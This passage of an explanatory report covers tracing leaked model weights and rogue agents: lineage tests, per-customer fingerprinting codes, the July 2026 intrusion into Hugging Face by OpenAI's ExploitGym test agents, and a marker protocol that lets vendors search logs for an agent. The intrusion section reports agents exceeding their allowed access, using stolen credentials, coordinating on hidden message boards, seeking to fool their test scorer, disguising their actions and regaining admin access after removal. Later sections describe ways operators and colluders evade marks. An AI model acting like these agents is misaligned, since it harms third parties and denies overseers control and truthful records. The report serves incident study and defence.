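Suppose a layer has four units, and units 1, 2, 3 and 4 pair with units 1, 2, 4 and 3. The sum of d² is 2, so r is 0.8. If they pair with 3, 1, 4 and 2 instead, the sum is 10 and r is 0. Four units are too few to show that two models are related, but real layers have thousands, so even a small positive r would be unlikely between unrelated models. The test produces a p-value, the probability that unrelated models would have a correlation at least as high.

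Zhu and colleagues ran the test on all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same architecture. It identified all 69 related pairs, with p-values too small for the computer to represent. One of the related models, Llemma, had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount Meta used to train Llama 2.

They also compared Llama 2 with Miqu, and the p-value was again too small to represent. It was 0.57 between Llama 2 and the later Llama 3.1. The Miqu result supports Mensch's account of where the model came from. Since he said the leaked version was quantised, the result also suggests that quantising didn't hide the relationship. The test can't show that Mistral did the further training, though Mistral could check that against its own files.

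Someone can hide a model's origin from this test by shuffling the units after fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues designed a second test that uses two sets of weights in each layer, which must stay in the same order as each other for the model to work. It pairs the units of the two models once with each set and checks whether the pairings agree. Shuffling changes both pairings in the same way, so they still agree. The test still worked after the researchers retrained any one of a model's 32 layers from scratch. Its false-positive rate comes from trials on unrelated models, whereas the first test's rate follows from the mathematics.

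Distillation, which means training a new model on another model's outputs, is harder to classify. Zhu and colleagues count a distilled model as unrelated because it starts from its own random weights. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, draw the line in the same place. On small benchmarks, their test perfectly separated fine-tuned, pruned and quantised descendants from distilled and independent models. (Pruning means removing parts of a model to make it smaller.)

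Cisco's free Model Provenance Kit combines five measurements of a model's weights and can search a database of about 150 base models. It misclassified 4 of 111 test pairs, all involving drastic changes such as distilling a 12-layer model into one with 4 layers. Someone who distils a stolen model may therefore get much of its ability without leaving evidence in the weights.

### Comparing the answers

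A copy often runs on a machine the investigator can't inspect, behind a website or inside an agent. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, need only its answers:

1. Choose many random prompts that have no obvious next word.
2. Record the first token that each model produces: the suspect, the possible parent and several unrelated "control" models.
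3. Calculate how often the suspect agrees with the possible parent and with each control.
4. Conclude that the suspect derives from the parent only if it agrees with the parent significantly more often than with every control.

Suppose the suspect agrees with the possible parent on 520 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 430. The gap is 9 percentage points, about four times its standard error, and chance would produce a gap that large less than once in 30,000 tries. If the suspect agreed with the possible parent on only 450 prompts, the gap would be smaller than one standard error, and the test would find no relationship.

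In trials on over 600 models with up to 4 billion parameters, the test found 80–90% of derived models using 3,000 prompts, and 90–95% of the relationships it reported were real. More prompts uncovered more derived models but also caused more false alarms, because the test began to pick up similarities unrelated to descent.

The choice of controls matters even more. With only four controls chosen at random from a varied set of models, fewer than 10% of the reported relationships were real. If the suspect specialises in writing code and none of the controls do, an unrelated coding model can look like its parent.

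Similar answers are weaker evidence that two models are related than similar weights are. Zhu and colleagues found that CodeLlama, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, gave answers less like Llama 2's than the first Llama did, even though Meta had trained the first Llama separately.

*Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) found a similar discrepancy when comparing NVIDIA's Nemotron models with Alibaba's Qwen models. For the Nemotron models whose weights NVIDIA developed itself, Qwen models made up 11.9% of the nearest neighbours by weights, which matched Qwen's 12.0% share of the catalogue. By behaviour, the figure was 20.4%, against a 14.9% share of a different catalogue. NVIDIA has used Qwen models to generate training data, which may be why these Nemotron models behave like Qwen models without having their weights.

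Nikolić and colleagues also assume that nobody is altering the suspect's answers to evade the test. *Stemma* (2026), a newer method that also needs only the suspect's text replies, makes the same assumption.

### The order of the training data

A developer has one more piece of evidence, the order in which its model saw the training data. Models remember text from late in training slightly better than text from early on. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, turn this into a test. (A palimpsest is a parchment on which earlier writing remains faintly visible under later writing.)

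The developer takes a random sample of its training examples and measures the probability that the suspect model assigns to each one. It then uses an unrelated model to adjust for how predictable each example is, and checks whether examples from later in the training run tend to have higher probabilities. Developers usually shuffle their data, so a model from another training run should show no such trend, even if it was trained on the same data. The test therefore avoids the main source of false alarms in comparing answers.

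The correlation is typically only between 0.001 and 0.1, but a large enough sample makes it unmistakable. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested over 40 fine-tuned versions of open models and got p-values of about one in 100 million or less for all but six. The three with the weakest results escaped detection only after fine-tuning that made them much worse at predicting ordinary text.

The method can also work on text alone, which would help with an agent that posts messages but doesn't answer an investigator's prompts. One version needs several hundred thousand tokens. Another needs far less text, but the developer has to repeat the last part of training with the data in a different order, then check whether the original model assigns the text a higher probability than the retrained ones do. With a 7-billion-parameter model, 640 tokens gave a median p-value of 0.0014, though the results varied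 widely. In trials on very small models, this version stopped working after fine-tuning on about 1% as many documents as the original training used.

### Why exact copies don't show who came first

All these tests can connect a copy to a known model, but none of them can put identical copies in order. Viruses mutate as they spread, which can help epidemiologists work out the order of infections. Suppose one patient's virus has mutations 1 and 2, a second's has 1, 2 and 3, and a third's has 1, 2, 3 and 4. The second patient probably came between the other two in the chain of infection, even if none of them remembers meeting the others. The method is less useful when a virus passes between several people without mutating, because their samples are then identical.

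Software can copy a file of many gigabytes without a single error, so the twentieth copy of a model's weights in a chain is identical to the first unless someone changes them. When Palisade's agent copied itself across four countries, even a perfect lineage test would have given the same result on all four machines, and only logs could show the order in which the copies were made.

Later fine-tuning can take the place of mutation. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, point out that fine-tuning makes a model better at predicting the examples it trained on, and that models derived from it inherit this improvement. If someone fine-tunes a model on legal questions and someone else fine-tunes the result on medical questions, the second model will be much better than the first at the medical examples and about as good at the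 legal ones. This suggests the second model is the child, since the first has no similar advantage over it.

Ogawa and colleagues tested this on 25 family trees, most of which had seven models. They identified the right parent 74% of the time, compared with about 17% for random guessing in a tree of seven. But they knew which tasks the models had trained on and which model was the original, and they had every model in the tree. A leak investigator is unlikely to have all of this, and missing copies are the reason for tracing. *Witness Overlap* (2026) describes an earlier method, MoTHer, which infers the direction of descent from statistics of the weights, but it too requires the weights to have changed.

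Quantising can also reveal which copy came first, because nobody can restore the lost precision. One user wrote in *Might consider attribution*, a Hugging Face discussion page for the leaked model, that people had already converted Miqu back to a higher-precision format several times. A converted file contains only the rounded values, at least until someone trains it further, so an investigator could tell that it came after the quantised version.

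For agents that consist of text files, shared memories, like the notes that copies inherited in Anthropic's test, could show where two lines of descent separated. They can't show which agent is the parent, because the original keeps writing after someone copies it. For example, two agents' diaries might share 40 entries and then differ, and they would do so whichever agent came first. To identify the parent, the investigator would need a dated note about the copying or a vendor's log.

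### A different mark for each recipient

A developer that gives its weights to several customers can prepare for a leak by making each copy slightly different. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) does this with fingerprints, which are secret prompts paired with unusual responses that the model is trained to give. If each customer's copy is trained on different fingerprints, the developer can put the prompts to a leaked copy and see whose fingerprints it reproduces.

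The answers have to be unusual enough that other models won't give them, but sensible enough that learning them doesn't damage the model. Nasery and colleagues rank the possible next words by probability, skip the most likely ones that together account for 80% of the probability, and choose at random from the next three.

The developer secretly chose the right answer to each prompt from three options, so an unrelated model has at most a one-in-three chance of giving it. If a model gives the right answer to more than 60 of 100 prompts, the probability of a false match is below one in a million by the paper's formula. The developer can therefore recognise its model even if fine-tuning has erased more than a third of the fingerprints.

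Every further copy inherits the mark, so tracers can go straight from any detected copy to the leaked version, however many times people or agents have copied it since. In COVID-19, tracers had to go back one infection at a time and could lose the trail at any step. If five copies in a cluster contain two customers' marks, there were probably two leaks rather than one.

The mark identifies whose copy got out but not how. The customer may have published it, an employee may have taken it, or an intruder may have stolen it from the customer's servers. Proving which happened requires the customer's access logs.

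### Recipients who compare copies

Customers who work together can tamper with the marks. Suppose each copy has a code of six bits, and customers A and B compare theirs:

| Copy | Code |
|---|---|
| Customer A | 0 1 1 0 1 1 |
| Customer B | 0 0 1 1 1 0 |
| Leaked mixture | 0 0 1 0 1 1 |
| Customer C | 0 0 1 0 1 1 |

A's and B's codes differ in the second, fourth and sixth positions. A and B can choose either version in those positions, but they can't find the marks where their copies agree. If they take the second bit from B and the fourth and sixth from A, the result matches the code of customer C, who had nothing to do with the leak.

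A longer code makes such an accident much less likely. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) explains the general idea, called a fingerprinting code, with the example of film reviewers who splice together scenes from their own copies. The distributor can still identify at least one of these reviewers, as long as their number stays within a set limit and every scene comes from one of their copies.

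The mathematician Gábor Tardos designed the best-known such code. In outline, the distributor assigns the bits at random, with 1s rare in some positions and common in others. It then scores each recipient by comparing their bits with the leaked copy. Matches raise the score, especially where a match is unlikely, and mismatches lower it. An innocent recipient's score stays near zero on average, but the colluders can't all keep their scores low, because every bit in the leaked copy came from one of them.

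Tardos's original code has a length of:

100 × c² × ln(1/ε)

Here c is the largest number of colluders the code can handle, and ε is the probability of accusing a given innocent recipient. For three colluders and an ε of one in a million, the length is 100 × 9 × 13.8, or about 12,400 bits. If the developer has 1,000 recipients and wants at most a one-in-a-million chance of accusing any innocent one, ε has to be one in a billion, and the code needs about 18,700 bits.

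Current models seem to have room for such a code. Nasery and colleagues put 24,576 fingerprints into Llama-3.1-8B without noticeably degrading it, and report that the fingerprints persisted after ordinary fine-tuning. If the presence or absence of each fingerprint counts as one bit, that is enough for a code for three colluders or for four, which needs about 22,100 bits, but not for five, which needs about 34,500.

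Another problem, besides capacity, is that colluders can erase bits as well as choose between them. They can average their weights, which may make a mark too weak to read, or refuse to answer any prompt on which their copies disagree. According to *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users*, Tardos's code does not withstand this kind of deliberate erasure.

Nasery and colleagues give each copy a random selection of the fingerprints and report near-perfect detection against three colluders with just over 2,000 fingerprints in total, about 500 in each copy. That total is far lower than Tardos's formula requires, but the formula guarantees a very low error rate whichever bits the colluders choose.

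Work on other kinds of models suggests that simple marks aren't enough. *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) shows that people who combine their copies of an image model can produce a new copy whose mark doesn't reliably match any of the originals. It proposes making copies that work badly when combined.

*BlackCATT* (2026) studies federated learning, in which several participants train a model together and each receives a marked copy. Its developers train the marks to survive attacks that average copies together, and the marks mostly also survived an attack that mixes whole layers. They warn that a participant willing to accept a slightly worse model could still leak a copy from earlier in training, when the mark is weaker.

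### Why finding the leak doesn't bring the weights back

Within days, Mensch explained where Miqu had come from, but people who had downloaded it could keep using it. VentureBeat reported that the files were still on Hugging Face when he made his statement. He had left a comment there suggesting that the uploader "might consider attribution", and The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that Mistral seemed to have no plans to remove the files. Another user had already published an unquantised version, so deleting the original upload would not have stopped the model from spreading.

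A company can cancel a stolen password because its server checks the password at every login, but weights can run without any such check. Whoever has the file can run it on a computer with no internet connection, and if the developer's software required authorization, they could run the weights in different software.

Closing a leak quickly still limits how many people end up with the file. Suppose 100 people a day download it, and each holder passes it on to an average of 0.8 others. If the developer closes the leak after three days, 300 people have downloaded the file directly, and an average of 1,500 will eventually have it. If it takes ten days, the total is 5,000. Closing the leak a week earlier therefore prevents 3,500 copies, but not the other 1,500.

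To reduce the number of holders, the developer has to make it harder for them to pass the file on, for example by asking hosting sites to take down new uploads. If each holder passed the file to an average of 0.5 new holders instead of 0.8 from the start, the 300 downloads would lead to 600 holders in total.

Knowing the source also helps the developer look for the copies it can't recall. Once it has read the mark on one leaked copy, it can send secret prompts that reveal that mark to public services that might be running others. It should use a new set each time. Nasery and colleagues warn that a prompt may become public once someone has used it to prove ownership, and operators can then block it. This search won't find copies that people run privately, or agents that don't reply to strangers.

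## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, traced back to OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the company whose site had hosted Miqu. OpenAI had started the agents, which were sessions of two hosted models, on its own computers as part of a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Unlike in the Miqu case, nobody had copied any weights.

Tracing back one step from the agents therefore led to the source of this cluster, a test run with tens of thousands of sessions. As far as the published reports show, the agents started no further sessions, so tracing forward from one of them would have found no copies.

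Hugging Face began its investigation from the damage to its systems, and OpenAI began from an alert on its own network. On 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had shut the agents out, the two companies discovered that they were probably investigating the same incident.

### When the intrusion began

Published start dates range from 7 to 11 July because they refer to different events. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) starts on 7 July, when OpenAI launched the test runs. OpenAI's technical report starts on 8 July, when agents reached the public internet. Hugging Face's timeline starts on 9 July, with the earliest action the company could recover.

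Both companies say the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July, which is the best date for the intrusion itself. OpenAI's event log lists the first disclosure of internal data at 04:38 UTC that day. Agents had also used other people's Hugging Face credentials in May, but OpenAI has found no evidence connecting that to the July intrusion.

| Date (2026) | At Hugging Face | At OpenAI |
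|---|---|---|
| 27 June | | Responders trace an alert to ExploitGym agents that are using an improvised message board, and let the test continue |
| 5–7 July | | Responders find more serious tampering, rebuild the affected service and restart the tests |
| 8 July | | Agents reach the internet and set up new message boards |
| 11 July | Agents enter production systems | |
| 13 July | The company cuts off their access | |
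| 16 July | The company discloses the intrusion without knowing who was responsible | |
| 17 July | | The company asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected its data |
| 19 July | | A new alert leads responders to start shutting down ExploitGym |
| 20 July | The company confirms that some of its evidence matches OpenAI's | The company finds that its agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | | The company says so publicly |
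| 26 August | | OpenAI publishes its technical report, and Wijk and colleagues publish theirs |

The trace came too late to stop the intrusion, but it let OpenAI stop the ExploitGym test, which was still running on 19 July and could have led to more intrusions. Agents were still using the message board after 13 July, and by the 19th some of them had gained extensive control of OpenAI's own research systems.

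### What each company could see

Hugging Face could see what the agents had done on its systems. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the company reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events and concluded that an autonomous agent system was responsible, but didn't know which model was behind it. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* says Hugging Face also reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

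The traffic didn't show which vendor the agents came from. A request to a server normally shows the sender's network address and account, but the agents used other people's credentials and sent many requests through outside services, including a machine that a customer had rented from Modal, a cloud computing company. Some commands reached the compromised servers through files on Hugging Face's public platform, so those servers had no direct connection to the agents.

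The commands wouldn't have identified the model either, since many capable models can write similar ones. The provenance tests described in the last section would have been little help, because Hugging Face had no way to send the agents test prompts. And about 95% of the agents in the attack ran an internal research model that OpenAI had never released, so outsiders had nothing to compare them with.

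The one direct clue was the name of an OpenAI server, which turned up in Hugging Face's investigation. It isn't clear when anyone there noticed the name or what they made of it. Like the address of Witty's Patient Zero, it was a good reason to contact the server's owner but didn't prove the owner was responsible.

OpenAI had records of the agents' sessions, including their commands, messages to each other and written reasoning, but didn't connect them with the intrusion when Hugging Face disclosed it. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer, still unaware that its own agents were involved.

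Hugging Face had described the intrusion as the work of "an autonomous AI agent", whereas OpenAI's records showed that about 700 agents took part. Hugging Face also had to infer the attacker's motives from its actions. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

The agents' reasoning gave more direct evidence of their motives. Many had received test tasks that were impossible to complete in the intended way, and they wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Wijk and colleagues used an AI model to classify why 100 agents joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment. The model classified 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it.

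### What connected the two investigations

OpenAI got from an internal alert to Hugging Face in five steps:

1. On 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's research systems, and responders linked it to ExploitGym.
2. They found that an earlier ExploitGym run had used a file stored on another company's platform, which OpenAI calls Organization 1.
3. The file led them to a single account on that platform, where agents had been storing material for their attacks.
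4. Among the account's files, responders found Hugging Face credentials, so they contacted Hugging Face.
5. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the intrusion. It had also come across the same Organization 1 account and the name of OpenAI's server.

The matching credentials were not conclusive on their own, since several attackers can hold the same stolen password. OpenAI says only that the match made it possible that both companies were investigating one incident. The storage account was stronger evidence, because two unrelated attackers are unlikely to keep their files in the same obscure place. With the server name as well, a coincidence was very unlikely.

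This resembles the pooling of contact lists in the COVID-19 simulations. The two companies only had to compare their findings and look for entries that appeared in both lists. Neither had to reconstruct the full path from an agent to a Hugging Face server.

The trace also depended on luck. The agent activity that set off the alert on 19 July targeted OpenAI's own systems and played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. Without that alert, OpenAI would have needed some other reason to investigate.

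Around 26 May, more than six weeks before the intrusion, an internal OpenAI team saw agents using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access. On 27 June, responders connected the message board to ExploitGym but advised that there was no need to stop the run. After the more serious discovery on 5 July, OpenAI repaired the affected service and restarted its cybersecurity tests two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of the signals could have triggered an earlier response.

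After finding the source, OpenAI traced forward from it and identified other outside parties whose accounts or machines the agents had used, including the Organization 1 account holder and the customer at Modal. It also disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created.

Ending the sessions would not have been enough. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. Like the infected documents in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, this material could affect agents that had never had contact with the agents that made it.

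### How investigators counted the agents

OpenAI invited outside researchers to examine the agents' behaviour. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, worked with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 of free model access to analyse the records.

Their two main sources were a copy of the main message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning.

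The way OpenAI selected the transcripts strongly affected how much of the agents' activity they covered. It first supplied about 285, chosen mostly by searching for known steps of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face or of particular vulnerabilities. When the researchers took 15 messages about the attack and searched this set for the agents that wrote them, they found only three. OpenAI later found six, and in a larger check the set covered roughly 30% of agent activity.

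OpenAI then searched the ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July for the board's location together with the two letters that agents put at the start of their messages. This returned 1,196 transcripts, close to the final estimate of roughly 1,200 agents on the board. It worked much better than the earlier search, which could find only agents whose actions resembled those investigators already knew about, because it looked for a place that all the agents had visited.

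To check for missing agents, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random and had an AI model look for the author of each. The model found the exact action that posted 93 of them and identified a likely author for six more. The researchers conclude that the agents in their transcripts produced well over 95% of the board's activity. One miss in 100 fits that conclusion, but a sample of this size can't rule out that missing agents produced about 5%.

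The figure of 700 attackers is less certain. An AI model read all the transcripts and marked agents that had attacked Hugging Face or clearly helped, for example by searching for leaked credentials. The total so counted includes agents that never connected to Hugging Face's servers, and some agents may have taken part only briefly.

The order of events is also partly an estimate, because the transcripts didn't record when each action took place. The researchers estimated the times from moments when an agent happened to check a clock. When they tested this method on known times, half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds, 99.8% were within five minutes, and the worst was off by about nine hours. The estimates are accurate enough to date the main stages of the attack, but not always to show which of two agents acted first.

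### What the records could not settle

Some of the evidence came from agents that had tried to falsify it. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, an agent had disguised actions as something else. The disguised actions that the researchers found were small, obvious tests, but more skilful falsification would have been harder to find.

Agents could also have altered the message board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, since they had gained enough access to edit or delete messages the day before. Wijk and colleagues think significant tampering is unlikely but can't rule it out. They also found that agents had exchanged some files and messages outside the board, and that many transcripts had gaps.

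The researchers could not explain why many agents stopped at the same moment, around 01:30 UTC on 12 July. They suspect an outside process ended the sessions, because the agents hadn't discussed running out of time. Events after 13 July fell outside the period OpenAI set, and the agreed questions didn't cover intrusions unrelated to the attack on Hugging Face.

A further weakness is that the researchers couldn't read all the transcripts themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It made mistakes that they took some time to notice, and it tended to accept the attacking agents' own view of what they were doing. The researchers saw no sign that it had lied to protect other agents, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed.

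### Was the activity concentrated?

A few agents did much of the coordinating. One, which called itself PHASEONE followed by a number, sent about 10% of the work assignments on the board during its active periods. If 1,200 agents had shared this work equally, each would have sent less than 0.1%. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received assignments that originated with this agent, either directly or through others.

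An AI model identified 11 agents, fewer than 2% of participants, as the main coordinators of the attack on Hugging Face. This agent wasn't one of them. All 11 had stopped by early on 12 July, and activity against Hugging Face fell sharply afterwards. It's hard to say how much their absence contributed to the drop, because many ordinary participants stopped at the same time.

Wijk and colleagues also describe the board's traffic as highly concentrated when they give more weight to messages that changed what other agents did. But there seems to be no published estimate of k or of the share of the attack that the busiest agents carried out. An agent that assigns work to hundreds of others may perform few of the actions itself.

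OpenAI's records could probably support an estimate of k, a measure of how unevenly agents recruited each other, because the researchers matched many messages to the agents that wrote and read them. This k would describe how participation spread, as in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, not how agents made copies.

Recruitment was fast. An agent with an impossible task started the main board by asking for help, and within three hours of its first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined the attack.

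Removing the agent that started the board might have made little difference. Other agents had independently set up a smaller board about five hours earlier, and agents in previous runs had been using message boards since May. The environment they all shared was the more useful source to find. Japan's investigators similarly often found the venue of an outbreak without finding the person who had brought the virus there.

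### Searches that started with the developer

The investigation began after Hugging Face noticed the intrusion. A developer can also search its own records for intrusions that nobody has noticed. Anthropic did this with 141,006 of its evaluation runs and found three intrusions, about one per 47,000 runs.

The review resembles the testing of students without symptoms in Leuven, which found infections the students hadn't noticed. One person spending five minutes on each run would need about 11,750 hours to read them all, so a developer has to use software to pick out the runs worth checking, and will miss any that the software fails to recognise.

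On 18 June, before the Hugging Face intrusion, another OpenAI agent case occurred when one of the company's agents opened non-public files on a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September.

| Case | Agents gained access | OpenAI found out | OpenAI told the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July, 9 days later | 20 July, 9 days after the access |
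| Medicare portal | 18 June | August, 6 to 11 weeks later | 10 September, 12 weeks after the access |

Most of the difference comes from how long OpenAI took to find out. It told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, but waited at least ten days before telling the Australian government. The delay may have been longer for the three intrusions in Anthropic's review, since Anadolu Agency reports that they dated back to April and Anthropic disclosed them on 30 July.

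Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion itself, replaced its credentials and published what it knew, so OpenAI could compare its own findings with that account. This probably shortened the trace, though two cases aren't enough to establish that. The Medicare case also differed in scale, since it involved only one agent opening some files, which is likely to leave much less evidence than hundreds of agents attacking a company for two days.

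### Who owned the evidence

Neither company could have completed the trace alone. Hugging Face could establish what had happened to its systems, but only OpenAI could look up which sessions were responsible. OpenAI had records of those sessions from the start but didn't recognise their significance until it found the stolen credentials.

Hugging Face and OpenAI were able to combine their evidence because Hugging Face had published a disclosure and OpenAI contacted it again after finding the credentials. Hugging Face had no established way to ask all AI developers whether their agents were responsible. The next section describes a protocol meant to provide one.

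Even after the companies had connected the intrusion to OpenAI, the public depended on OpenAI for most of the details. Platformer points out that OpenAI was not required to publish so much and that it voluntarily gave outside researchers access. The researchers and OpenAI agreed on the questions to study, but OpenAI set the period they could examine, supplied the records and could remove non-public information from their report. The researchers say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise.

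Tracing back another step would lead from the test run to the model's training. OpenAI says the research model was trained while agents could use an earlier message board and reach the internet. The model may have learned to look for other agents during that training, but the published evidence doesn't establish this.

The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to ask whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs. To answer that for this model, they would need its training records and probably the model itself. Hugging Face has neither. Wijk and colleagues could read what the model's agents had written but couldn't run new tests on the model, because OpenAI had cut off access to it before they arrived.

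## From harmful agents and false accounts to one operator

Hugging Face could see what the agents were doing on its servers but had no quick way to find out whose they were. Chocron and colleagues propose a protocol for such cases. An investigator puts a marker where the agent will read it, and AI vendors search their logs for it. This works because an agent that uses a hosted model has to send the vendor the text it is working on.

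The protocol traces an agent to an account. If one operator has thousands of accounts, or is using someone else's, the investigator still has to identify the operator behind the account.

### A search in four steps

Suppose what seems to be an AI agent keeps emailing a small retailer to demand refunds for orders that don't exist. The retailer reports this to a police cybercrime unit, which has an arrangement with several vendors.

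1. The police have the retailer reply with an invented return number that appears nowhere else.
2. They note that the agent received the reply at 14:03, and ask each vendor to search its logs from 14:01 to 14:08 for the number.
3. Each vendor searches the sessions that were active in those seven minutes. One of them finds the number in a single session.
4. That vendor looks up the account behind the session. It can warn or suspend the account holder, or identify them to the police if the law allows.

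The vendors do the searching, so the police never see other customers' sessions. If several agents are emailing the retailer, the police can send each one a different number. If a vendor finds several of these numbers under the same account, the agents probably have one operator, and the vendor can check that account for agents nobody has reported.

The police may not need to plant anything. Any passage the agent has already read will work if it is long enough to be unique among the sessions searched and the vendor still has the logs. Hugging Face could have used text from its internal files, but OpenAI would have had to search the logs of its own tests as well as its customers' sessions.

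An agent might also save the return number in its memory files. If someone then copied those files, the number would probably appear in the copies' sessions too, so a later search could find those sessions. Chocron and colleagues don't test this. The vendor would also have to search weeks of logs instead of minutes.

### Markers that survive rewriting

The return number is a lexical marker, meaning an exact string of characters. It works well if the operator isn't trying to hide. An operator who is trying to hide can use software to reword everything before it reaches the vendor, which may remove the number.

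Chocron and colleagues' answer is the semantic marker, a property of the content such as the writer's mood, the topic of a conversation or the purpose of a web page. Rewording usually leaves these intact. One property can't identify a session, since many people write angry emails, so the protocol uses a combination. The police draw k properties at random from a longer list, keep the choice secret, and write a reply that has all of them. The vendor runs a classifier on each session and reports those in which it finds at least m of the k. (This k has nothing to do with the dispersion parameter.)

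The list includes properties the agent needs for its work. An agent trying to persuade someone to give a refund does better if it knows whether that person is annoyed or sympathetic. If the operator's software removes the annoyance from the reply, the vendor loses part of the marker, but the agent also misjudges the person.

The secret choice makes removal harder. Suppose the police choose five properties from a list of 30 and the vendor requires three of them. An operator who removed the same ten properties from everything the agent read would escape 19% of the time. To be certain of escaping, the operator would have to remove 28.

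### Results in three settings

Chocron and colleagues tested the protocol on three kinds of agent. For agents that talk to people, they generated 200,000 conversations and left about 180,000 unmarked to measure false matches. For agents that collect web pages, they marked pages from a sample of 10,000 and compared them with about 200,000 unmarked pages. The third kind was an agent they built to break into practice websites. They gave it 15 challenges and recorded 300 unmarked sessions, using half to set the classifier's thresholds and half to measure false matches.

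With lexical markers, exact search recovered every code that reached the model. In the hacking exercises, the researchers put a filter between the websites and the agent to remove anything that looked like an identifier. Markers in filenames or visible text still reached the model 70–90% of the time. The agent solved 46% of challenges without a filter, 27% with a general filter and 9% with one that looked specifically for markers. Although filtering made the agent less successful, lexical markers still aren't secure, because careful rewording could remove a code and keep the meaning.

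The next table gives results for semantic markers when the researchers planted five properties. "General rewriting" means rephrasing everything without knowing the list of properties, and "targeted rewriting" means changing whatever matches the list.

| Setting | Properties required | Found, no rewriting | Found, general rewriting | Found, targeted rewriting | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
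| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

General rewriting made little difference except in conversations. Targeted rewriting hid four conversations in five but few web pages, probably because a page repeats its purpose in headings, menus and text. Planting more properties helps. When the researchers planted nine properties in each conversation and required four to recognise it, they could still recognise 47% of conversations after targeted rewriting.

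The evidence that rewriting harms the agent is weaker than the evidence on detection. Targeted rewriting more than doubled the length of messages and lost over a quarter of the names and numbers in them, but the researchers didn't measure whether a scam would have been less effective. In the hacking exercises, targeted rewriting cut the share of challenges solved from 39% to 17% with six properties and from 31% to 9% with seven. With five, the agent did slightly better with rewriting than without it. That comparison used only 28 sessions for each condition, so the individual figures are unreliable.

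An operator who knows the list could instead have the agent ignore any content with too many of the listed properties. Ordinary content has these properties too, so in the researchers' tests this filter discarded 84% of unmarked conversations, 46% of web pages and 43% of hacking sessions.

The detection rates may be somewhat too high, because the marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones and gave the classifier more material to analyze. The researchers did not compare marked and unmarked samples of equal length.

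### What a search costs the vendor

The amount of computation a search requires depends on how many sessions were active in the time window, not on the size of the whole log. Chocron and colleagues timed searches for lexical markers on up to 13,000 sessions and found that search time rose in proportion to the number of sessions. Comparing tokens, which is how vendors already store the text, was about twice as fast as comparing characters. Searching for semantic markers takes more computation because the vendor has to run a classifier on every session in the window.

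Checking false matches could be a bigger burden than the computing. If 13,000 conversations were active and 1.5% matched by chance, somebody would have to look through 195 false matches to find the right session. At the web setting's rate of 10.6%, there would be nearly 1,400. A stricter rule, which required six of nine properties to match, cut the rate for conversations to 0.2%, or 26 false matches, but it found only 79% of marked conversations. A large vendor could have a million sessions in the window, and then even a 0.2% rate would produce 2,000 false matches.

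The authority could repeat the search with newly chosen properties and keep only the accounts that match both times. If chance matches in the two searches were independent, 0.2% would become four in a million, and the chance of finding the right account would fall from 79% to 62%. Chocron and colleagues don't report such a test, and the matches may well not be independent. An unmarked hacking session had an average of 6.3 of the 28 listed properties, so the chance p of any one property was about 0.225. If properties occurred independently, the chance of at least four out of five would be:

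5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵ = 1.1%

The measured rate was 3.6%, probably because related properties tend to occur together. Some sessions are therefore much more likely than others to match by chance, and could match again in a second search.

### Agents that a marker won't find

The protocol depends on reaching the agent, which is easy if the agent answers emails or calls. Otherwise the investigator has to predict where it will go next, for example to the next machine in a company's network, and leave the marker there. If the guess is wrong, the search finds nothing, but it doesn't incriminate anyone.

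Vendors must also cooperate and keep logs that link each session to an account. No vendor took part in the tests. If one of six vendors refuses to search and the other five find nothing, the investigator can't tell whether the agent uses the sixth vendor or no vendor.

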